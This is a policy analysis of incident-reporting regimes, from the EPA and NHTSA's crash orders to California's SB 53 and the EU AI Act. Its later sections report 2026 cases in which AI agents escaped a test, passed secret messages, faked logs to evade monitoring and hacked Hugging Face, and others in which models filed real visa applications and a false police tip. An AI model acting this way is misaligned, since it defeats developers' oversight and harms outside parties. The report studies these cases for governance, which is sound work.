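The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried leniency where firms are to blame. Under its Audit Policy, launched in 1995, it reduces or waives penalties for firms that find a violation, promptly disclose it, correct it and take steps to prevent another. It also gives a loose assurance that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution. The policy excludes violations that did serious harm and those similar to another the firm committed in the past several years. Without the second exclusion, a firm could repeatedly save money by breaking a rule and avoid the penalty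 by confessing.

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Toffel and Short studied how these facilities fared afterwards under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Regulators inspected them less often after they disclosed, especially if they had good records, and the facilities later had fewer recorded violations. Inspectors may have been more lenient with firms that had been honest, which could explain part of the fall. But the published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), also found that these firms' environmental performance improved, which lenient inspections could not explain.

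Even so, the study does not show that leniency makes firms behave better. Firms that disclose may already have decided to clean up, and Toffel and Short mainly asked whether disclosure is a reliable sign that a firm polices itself well. Such a sign is still useful to an agency with too few inspectors, because it can send them to other firms.

Using disclosure this way is risky if careless firms can also reduce their inspections by confessing. *Should you turn yourself in*, a study of hazardous waste, found that facilities that disclosed violations also faced fewer inspections, but those with poor records benefited more than those with good ones. Toffel and Short found the opposite for air pollution, where facilities with good records benefited more. Regulators seem to differ in how they interpret disclosures, and rewarding the worst offenders most would make sense only if they had really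 changed.

Leniency may also lead firms to report mostly small problems to the agency. Toffel and Short cite Pfaff and Sanchirico's argument that firms do not use the policy for significant violations because it is a bad deal for them. Freight B's managers similarly received plenty of reports but little useful detail.

### Two channels for different events

The evidence does not support replacing compulsory reports with confidential ones. Firms tend to disclose violations when they fear that the regulator will catch them anyway. Toffel and Short summarise their earlier research, which found that facilities were more likely to confess if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. Protecting firms that report makes reporting less risky, but a regulator that offered leniency while cutting inspections would probably receive fewer confessions,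 because staying silent would become less risky too.

Evaluating a confidential scheme also requires an accident record. Ranney and colleagues could judge the rail programme only because the railroads counted derailments separately from the confidential reports. The reports alone could not have shown that Freight B had done no better than the rest of its railroad. But they let workers explain why a switch keeps getting damaged, which derailment counts do not show.

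The two channels conflict least when they cover different events. Rail workers can use the confidential programme for known mistakes only if the event is below the FRA's accident threshold and nobody was hurt. The EPA and the aviation regulator set similar limits based on serious harm. These limits preserve accountability for the worst outcomes, but which side of the limit an event falls on depends partly on luck, since the same careless act may derail a train one day and do nothing the next. A regulator can reduce this problem by promising not to use a worker's report as evidence, while remaining free to act on reckless behaviour it discovers in another way.

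## What have compulsory reports of automated-vehicle crashes and medical AI failures shown?

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required carmakers and robotaxi companies to report certain crashes in which software was driving or helping to drive, whether or not the software was at fault. It does so under Standing General Order 2021-01. Medical devices that use AI have no reporting scheme of their own, so their makers report failures under the FDA's ordinary device rules. The vehicle scheme has produced far more evidence, partly because many cars record their own crashes.

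### Which crashes companies must report

The order applies only to companies it names. NHTSA served the first version on 108, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order covers "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a driverless taxi.

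A company must report a crash if either kind of system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Software that hands control back to the driver two seconds before impact therefore still counts. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets these deadlines:

| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
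| Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or an airbag went off | 5 days | 5 days |
| None of these, but a vehicle needed towing | 5 days | No report |
| Only damage, probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

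The reporting deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified the information. The maximum penalty for a late, incomplete or untruthful report is $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

These fines are much larger than OSHA's. In the earlier example of the broken leg, reporting saved money only if the chance of discovery was above 29%. A carmaker that filed 90 days late would face a maximum fine of about $2.5 million, so if reporting cost it the same $2,000, reporting would save money if the chance of discovery was above about 0.08%.

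### Why reports from before and after June 2025 don't match

Under earlier versions of the order, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and they had to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems even if the only consequence was a towed vehicle. The new order requires reports of tow-away crashes involving these systems only if they also meet one of the more serious criteria, as Consumer Reports pointed out when NHTSA announced the change.

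NHTSA added a $1,000 damage threshold for reporting driverless-vehicle crashes, with exceptions. A crash in which a robotaxi scrapes a parked car must still be reported even if the damage is below the threshold, while one in which another driver gently bumps a robotaxi at a red light might not be. This sensibly cuts paperwork, since the first kind of crash reveals more about the software. But it also makes robotaxis look at fault in a larger share of reported crashes than before.

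NHTSA also largely stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. Suppose a driverless fleet has 100 minor crashes a year, including 40 cheap bumps by other drivers that no longer need reporting. Under the old rules, the manufacturer and the operator both report 30 of the 100. The old rules would produce 130 reports and the new ones 60, a fall of 54% with no change in how the cars drive.

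Researchers can correct for part of the rule change's effect on the data. Reports on the same crash share an identifier in the data on NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, so researchers can remove the duplicates. Crashes with less than $1,000 in damage are harder to remove from the older records, because companies had no such threshold to apply at the time. NHTSA keeps the reports from before 16 June 2025 in a separate archive, and anyone who joins the two files without adjusting them will find an apparent improvement caused by the rule change.

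### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff described the crash to NHTSA by video call the next morning and did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. Cruise sent NHTSA the video the same day. It also filed its one-day report, which asked for a written description of events before, during and after the crash. Neither that report nor the ten-day report mentioned the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash.

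Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, which by a rough count is close to the maximum. One report stayed incomplete for 31 days and the other for 23, and 54 days at the 2025 maximum daily rate comes to $1,505,196. The order does not explain how the two sides reached the figure, and it also settled any other reporting violations up to that date.

In November 2024 Cruise also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise cooperate and improve its compliance. California's utilities commission had already fined the company $112,500 over the incident, and the victim reportedly received between $8 million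 and $12 million (SFist, 2024).

The fines total about $2.1 million. If an honest report would have lost Cruise more business than that, the fines alone would not have made honesty the cheaper choice, even if Cruise had been certain to be caught. Losing its licence mattered more. California's motor vehicle department revoked it, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and a month after the crash it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Fortune (2024).

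Recorded data made this omission much easier to discover than most. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise, whereas in the roof-fall case the employer coached workers to lie and an inspector had to get the truth from frightened people. But Cruise left out the dragging even though NHTSA had the footage, so a high chance of discovery did not ensure an honest report. Video also helps only if someone watches it and compares it with the written account. Cruise's review of its older reports found four more that needed extra detail, all about low-speed crashes without serious injuries.

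Checking more footage seems feasible because there are few driver-assistance reports. Companies filed about 2,900 between July 2021 and December 2025, or fewer than two a day, while device manufacturers sent the FDA about 3,600 reports a day. NHTSA could ask for the recorded data from a random sample of crashes and check whether the reports match it.

### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla on 19 August 2025, after finding that the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla was required to report most of them within one or five days of receiving notice. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla filed many of the late reports in a single batch and others over time, and blamed a fault in its data collection that it said it had fixed. NHTSA wanted to find out what caused the delays and whether the fix worked (Claims Journal, 2025). It followed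 up in September with a formal request for information.

When a company files a large batch of old reports, it may have found and fixed an honest mistake, or it may have stopped withholding them. Everhart and colleagues could not tell which had happened with medical devices. NHTSA has a better chance, because a car that transmits crash data should leave a record of when the company received it. If Tesla's systems received the data within minutes and staff did nothing for months, Tesla probably had notice and missed its deadline. If a fault kept the data from reaching anyone, an honest mistake is more plausible, although Tesla would still have lacked a way to detect the missing crashes.

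Late batches of reports also distort the public data. Reports of recent crashes may not have arrived yet, so the latest figures look better than they will a year later. Comparisons between years are more reliable when they use the date of the crash and leave out the most recent months.

### Carmakers that know less report less

Tesla filed 2,439 driver-assistance crash reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. Ford filed 35, and nine other carmakers filed fewer than ten each. These counts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) inquiry into two fatal crashes of Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free driver-assistance system.

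The gap appears to be due mainly to telematics, the equipment that lets a car send data to its maker. The NTSB found that 83% of Tesla's reports came from telematics. Ford's cars also had telematics, but Ford had not designed it to detect reportable crashes, and the cars did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off.

In February 2024 a Ford on BlueCruise hit a stationary car in San Antonio and killed the stationary car's driver. Ford learned of the crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum. The following month another Ford on BlueCruise killed two people in Philadelphia, and Ford learned of that crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. The Philadelphia car had automatically called the emergency services and sent Ford some crash data, but the data did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Ford reported both crashes after learning of them.

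Telematics explains only part of the gap. Without the crashes it learned of through telematics, Tesla would still have filed about 415 reports, about four times the next carmaker's 99. Tesla's drivers may use the system more or complain more often, or the cars may crash more often while it is on. The counts do not distinguish between these explanations. More than half of new cars from the other large manufacturers can also steer and control their speed, so the NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many of their crashes.

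The rule on notice therefore rewards carmakers that collect little crash data, because they file few reports and look safe in the public record. Companies must also pass on new information they receive after a crash, but they do not have to look for it. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA in May that any company technically able to monitor its cars should have to find and report their crashes. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) went further, recommending that new cars with these systems be required to notify their makers of every reportable crash.

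The NTSB's version would work better, because a duty based on what carmakers can monitor still gives them a reason to build cars that monitor less. Neither version would make the counts comparable right away, because older cars would stay on the road for many years.

### What crash counts can and can't show

The public data has been most useful for finding gaps in reporting. NHTSA could identify Tesla's late reports by comparing crash dates with filing dates, and the NTSB could show how little other carmakers knew about their own crashes. NHTSA also uses individual reports to choose which crashes to investigate, and it can order a recall if it finds a defect.

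The data cannot show which company's vehicles are safest, because the order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they travel. Suppose two robotaxi companies each report 20 crashes in a year. Company A's cars drove 2 million miles and company B's drove 10 million:

*crash rate = crashes ÷ miles driven*

If company A reports 10 crashes per million miles and company B reports 2, A's reported rate is five times B's. But A may operate in a crowded city centre and B in quiet suburbs. If human drivers have 8 comparable crashes per million miles in A's area and 1.6 in B's, each company's rate is 25% higher than the human rate in its area. And if B learned of only half its crashes, its true rate would be 4 per million miles, 2.5 times the human rate in its area.

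A fair comparison of robotaxis with human drivers requires miles driven in each location, similar crash detection, and human figures that count the same kinds of crash. Police records leave out many scrapes that robotaxi companies must report, so comparing those records with all reported robotaxi crashes makes robotaxis look worse than they are. Serious injuries and airbag deployments are a better basis for comparison because companies and police both record them more reliably.

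NHTSA knows that mileage matters, and its settlement with Cruise required the company to report every 90 days the number of vehicles and the miles they drove in each zip code. Extending this requirement to every robotaxi company would probably cost little, since they surely know where their cars go.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using other data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, compared crash rates of Nissan and BMW models that had driver assistance with those of the same or similar models that had only features such as automatic braking. According to the NTSB, the cars with driver assistance did not crash less often. The study covered models made between 2013 and 2019, so newer systems may do better or worse.

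Outsiders also often lack the details of a crash. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was built for, and the written account of what happened. Consumer Reports argued that companies should rarely be able to hide the account of a crash on a public road. Cruise's omission was in the written account, and when a company withholds that account, journalists and victims can't compare it with what they know.

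The order also leaves out dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. In September 2026 someone asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones, and linked to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which opened a review of the request on 9 October, lists no crashes among an estimated 1,000 vehicles. A regulator would want to know about such speeding before a child gets hurt, but NHTSA learned of the allegation from a member of the public. The Cruise settlement covered such events by requiring regular reports of known traffic violations.

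In May 2026 NHTSA was proposing to continue collecting crash reports for three more years. Probably no one can measure how much the order has improved safety, because it took effect for all the named companies at about the same time, leaving no comparison group, and there was no equivalent record of crashes beforehand.

### Why a wrong prediction rarely counts as a malfunction

Unlike a car crash, a mistake by medical software may leave no visible sign. Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for tumours in scans, and the manufacturer has shown that it finds 90% of them. If 100 patients a year have a tumour, the software will miss about ten. The FDA defines a malfunction as a device's failure to perform as specified, so these misses may not count because they are within the expected error rate.

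Suppose the hospital then buys a new scanner whose images look slightly different, and the software starts to miss 25 of the 100. Each miss looks just like the ten that everyone expected, with no error message or broken part. The doctor who also read the scan may take the blame. Another hospital may find the tumour a year later, and its staff may have no reason to ask what the software reported.

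A small hospital could not detect the problem even if its staff checked every case. With ten tumours a year, it would expect one miss, and by chance it would see three or more in about 7% of years. Detecting the problem would require active surveillance, which individual reports cannot replace. Someone would have to combine results from many hospitals and compare the software's predictions with later diagnoses.

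The FDA must also receive reports of deaths and serious injuries that a device may have helped cause, even if it worked as specified. But someone must first suspect the device. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found only two death reports for AI devices. Both involved a blood glucose monitor and described the death as unrelated to it. So few reported deaths could mean that AI devices are very safe or that people don't connect deaths with the software, and the reports don't show which. Users can check a glucose reading with a second test, so an error in one is easier to notice than a missed tumour.

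NHTSA's order avoids part of this difficulty because companies do not have to decide whether the software was to blame. The NTSB thought the collision-avoidance systems in the two Ford crashes probably could not have avoided the stationary vehicles, so those systems may well have worked as designed. Ford still had to report the crashes because BlueCruise was on. A similar rule for medical software could require a hospital to report any tumour that doctors find within, say, a year of the software clearing a scan. Many of these misses would be unavoidable. But if the hospital also reported how many scans the software had read and how many tumours it had found, the regulator could calculate the miss rate and notice a rise from 10% to 25%.

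## Which AI incidents must be reported today?

NHTSA's order covers any crash in which the software was running shortly beforehand, whether or not it was to blame. The laws for developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, mostly base the duty to report on harm instead. Such duties are already in force in California and the European Union, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. The first big case came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by themselves) escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into another company's computers. California officials concluded that the state's law did not require a report.

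### The duties and their dates

California's SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" if they have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The EU AI Act of 2024 contains two duties to report "serious incidents". One covers general-purpose models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The other, Article 73, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

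| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident, of four kinds | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised yearly summary | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
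| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, high-risk systems | Serious incident linked to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The regulator in the country where it happened | Officials must protect trade secrets | Set by each member state |

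Only the first two duties have much effect today. The duty on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). A 2026 regulation amending the AI Act postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Article 73 covers only providers of high-risk systems, so it applies to almost nobody until then. Even afterwards, makers of AI medical devices will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, because they already report deaths and injuries under the EU's device rules.

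The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for the vague requirement to report "without undue delay". Signatories agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen.

The fines differ as much as the deadlines. California can fine only developers whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so a $1 million fine is always less than 0.2% of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine is at least fifteen times as high as a share of revenue. Smaller Californian developers have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no fine if they fail to do so.

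From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, a fifth of California's normal limit, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, all three states' laws combine incident reporting with transparency and published safety frameworks. The Illinois law also requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls a first among the states. An auditor who can read a developer's internal records might find incidents that the developer never reported, much as Michigan's hospital files showed that injury reports were missing.

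### California's four triggers

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Trigger | Injury or realised harm needed? |
|---|---|
| **Weights:** unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), or their modification or removal, resulting in death or bodily injury | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| **Catastrophe:** harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises | Yes, and apparently on a huge scale |
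| **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

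A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The law makes the scale of harm part of the definition, so a developer would probably not have to tell the state about a model that stole $900 million without hurting anyone, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

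The 24-hour rule gives less early warning than it appears to, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Under three of the four triggers, people must have been harmed before the 24-hour deadline can apply.

The reporting duty seems to have narrowed before it became law. A press release from the office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, gave major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of what companies would have to report, though it may describe an earlier draft. A bill analysis by the California Legislature later listed an amendment limiting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

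The law's whistleblower section kept a slightly wider definition, under which the theft of a model's weights counts even if it only damages property. That definition helps decide which employees are protected, but it doesn't widen what the company must report. An employee might therefore be responsible for managing the risk of a theft that the company wouldn't have to report to the state.

### The Hugging Face break-in against each trigger

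In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents being tested had reached the internet without permission and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They were apparently trying to do better on a cybersecurity test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

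The known harm is too small to meet three of the triggers. The weights trigger requires a death or an injury, and nobody is known to have been injured, so it would not apply even if the agents had copied a frontier model. The agents left their test environment and attacked a company that had no part in it, which can fairly be called loss of control, but that trigger also requires a death or an injury. Their conduct matches the catastrophe trigger, because the law lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, but nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion.

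Whether the deception trigger applies is much less clear. METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Falsifying a log that the developer relies on looks like deception intended to defeat the developer's monitoring.

OpenAI could answer that this happened during an evaluation, but SB 53 exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. Mission Local describes this one as a cybersecurity test. If OpenAI designed it to measure hacking and not whether agents would deceive their own developer, the exemption probably doesn't apply.

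The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that no human had ordered, which is some evidence that a later group could do something far worse. But the agents seem to have been pursuing a better test result, and a break-in at one company is much less serious than 50 deaths. The law does not specify how much the risk must rise, or from what starting point. The developer makes that judgement first and has an interest in the answer. The text would have allowed California to decide that the deception trigger applied, although its actual decision is also defensible.

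Even if the trigger had applied, the start of the 15-day period would have been open to dispute, because it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May, while the agents escaped between June and July. A company that notices something odd in May but doesn't understand it until July can argue that it discovered the incident in July.

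### The same event under the EU definition

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The break-in doesn't appear to have hurt anyone, and a model-sharing site is hard to describe as critical infrastructure. Whether it seriously harmed property depends on what the attack cost and whether damage to computer systems counts. Fundamental rights are the most promising ground for requiring a report. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so if the agents reached Europeans' personal data, OpenAI might have had to report the incident even without injury or loss. The code of practice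 would make it easier to decide whether a report was due, since its five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly covers cyberattacks.

First, though, the Act has to apply. It excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that term describes planned field trials and fits an escape from a closed test badly. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers were contesting this.

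Other incidents in 2026 fall outside California's definition more clearly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice government form but found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. None of the applications went any further. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay of roughly two months. SB 53 would not have shortened the delay, because it did not require a report, and even if it had, the deadline would have started only when Anthropic noticed the tip. If officers had acted on the tip and injured someone, the loss-of-control trigger might have applied, even though the model's behaviour would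 have been the same.

### A failed test or a law with a narrower purpose?

Critics say SB 53 missed the first event it should have caught, the Hugging Face break-in. The law's preamble supports them, because in it the legislature named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers and wrote that prompt reports would keep the authorities informed of emerging risks. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and say California will need to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. An official record that omits the break-in is not much use for that purpose.

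Wiener blames Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stronger bill that he believes would have covered the break-in. It probably did come closer. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, even if nobody was hurt. But it too depended on a judgement about increased risk, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument against reporting.

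The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is sensible, because AI companies suffer phishing and stolen passwords like any other firm, and the state's emergency office doesn't need to hear about each one. But the argument is weaker in this case, because OpenAI was not the victim of the attack. As Hoefer points out, the computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas here the AI system was the source.

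The state can also point out that the public learned of the break-in anyway, but OpenAI controlled how much the public learned. The outside investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. OpenAI has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

A report under SB 53 might have given the state even less information. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A company that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. One paragraph could satisfy the law, and the public would not see it.

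### Nobody outside the state knows how many reports there are

California appears to have published no count of the reports it has received. Developers and the public can submit confidential reports through a portal, but its web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no figures. Cal OES must publish its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027, and the official listing for that summary, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows none filed yet.

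Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. She also said that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies had reached its thresholds for an incident report. If no incident has met the definition, compliance is hard to check, because a company that follows the law and one that ignores it will both have filed no reports.

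In November the governor's office referred to dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. This is a rough outside record of incidents. The emergency office had ruled out the best-known of them, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover similar intrusions by Anthropic and Meta models, or an OpenAI incident in May involving a German website. The official count for 2026 could therefore be close to zero despite dozens of known escapes that year.

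The yearly summary may not clear this up. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, and so few companies train frontier models that almost any detail could identify one. Victims are unlikely to supply the missing information. Hugging Face could have used the portal itself, but the law permits the office to review reports from the public without requiring it to, and a hacked company will often not know that an AI model was responsible.

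### How governments responded

On 18 September Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. These were to include widening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as those the large developers had recently disclosed. The order also covered independent inspectors based inside the labs and a "kill switch" for frontier models, an idea from the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. CalMatters' *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) attributed his change of mind to public alarm.

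The request for a new definition is in effect an admission that the old one was too narrow. A spokesperson for Newsom had told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". However, the law requires the state's technology department to recommend each year whether to revise the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident, so nothing in the law would have prompted the state to revisit it.

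The recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model, and set baseline standards for all AI developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

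California did not need an incident report to take legal action against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the break-in, and on 16 November the state sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. But such an investigation depends on the incident becoming public some other way.

In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

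The day after the task force's first formal meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that differs sharply from SB 53. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify, and the visa applications probably would too. An attack in which an outsider tricks the model into misbehaving generally would not. The guidance also covers near misses and asks companies to preserve evidence, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

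A clause in SB 53 could give such guidance some legal force. The emergency office may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead, and if it does, failing to meet the federal standard violates California law. It is uncertain whether the October guidance would qualify, since it is voluntary and focuses on a narrower class of events. A developer would also have little reason to choose a standard that required it to report more.

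The European Commission has used its power to demand information. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covering security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. The Commission also wanted to know whether the intrusions had affected any organisations in the EU.

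By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, and that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. It could then fine the companies without showing that either had failed to report a serious incident. If the companies defeat that approach by relying on the research exemption, the EU's reporting duty would not cover incidents in pre-release testing.

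## What does the evidence imply for reporting AI incidents?

Governments rewriting their AI reporting duties can draw on decades of incident reporting for workplace injuries, data breaches, medical devices and trains. Most of the lessons apply to AI developers, but some don't, because AI harms spread differently and the company that has to report usually holds the evidence.

### How AI differs from factories and hospitals

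Some features of AI should make a reporting duty easier to enforce. OSHA is responsible for millions of workplaces, whereas so few companies train frontier models that a regulator could audit all of them every year. AI systems can also log all their inputs and outputs, while most workplace accidents leave only witnesses and an injury as evidence. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, a regulator could compare the victim's records with the developer's account, as researchers in Michigan compared hospital files with employers' reports.

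Other features of AI make enforcement harder. A missing machine guard injures people at one factory, but a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy and may harm millions of users a little without producing a single event that anybody would call an accident. Causes are also hard to establish. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had combined to produce the problem. Outsiders had little chance of identifying the cause without the training records.

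Having few companies to regulate helps only with models that stay on their developers' computers. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts self-driving cars, where a few companies hold permits and can recall their fleets, with deepfakes, which people make with freely available software. Users had copied that software thousands of times before any regulator could act, and nobody can recall it. Abraham and colleagues estimate that deepfake incidents fell after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, but found no such benefit from later international declarations and laws. For models that anyone can download, a reporting duty may therefore have to fall on the platforms where the output appears.

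Logs, too, help only if someone notices what is in them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in its generative AI services, and automated monitors caught the rest. People reported only 13.7% of the incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) interprets the 38.3% as a sign of systematic gaps in automated monitoring.

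Most of these incidents were ordinary service failures rather than harm to anyone, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which partly explains the gap. But monitors probably do worse at catching harmful answers than outages, because a fluent wrong answer looks like any other answer and doesn't set off an alarm the way an unresponsive server does. Chen and colleagues note that users often find these failures first.

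### What should trigger a report?

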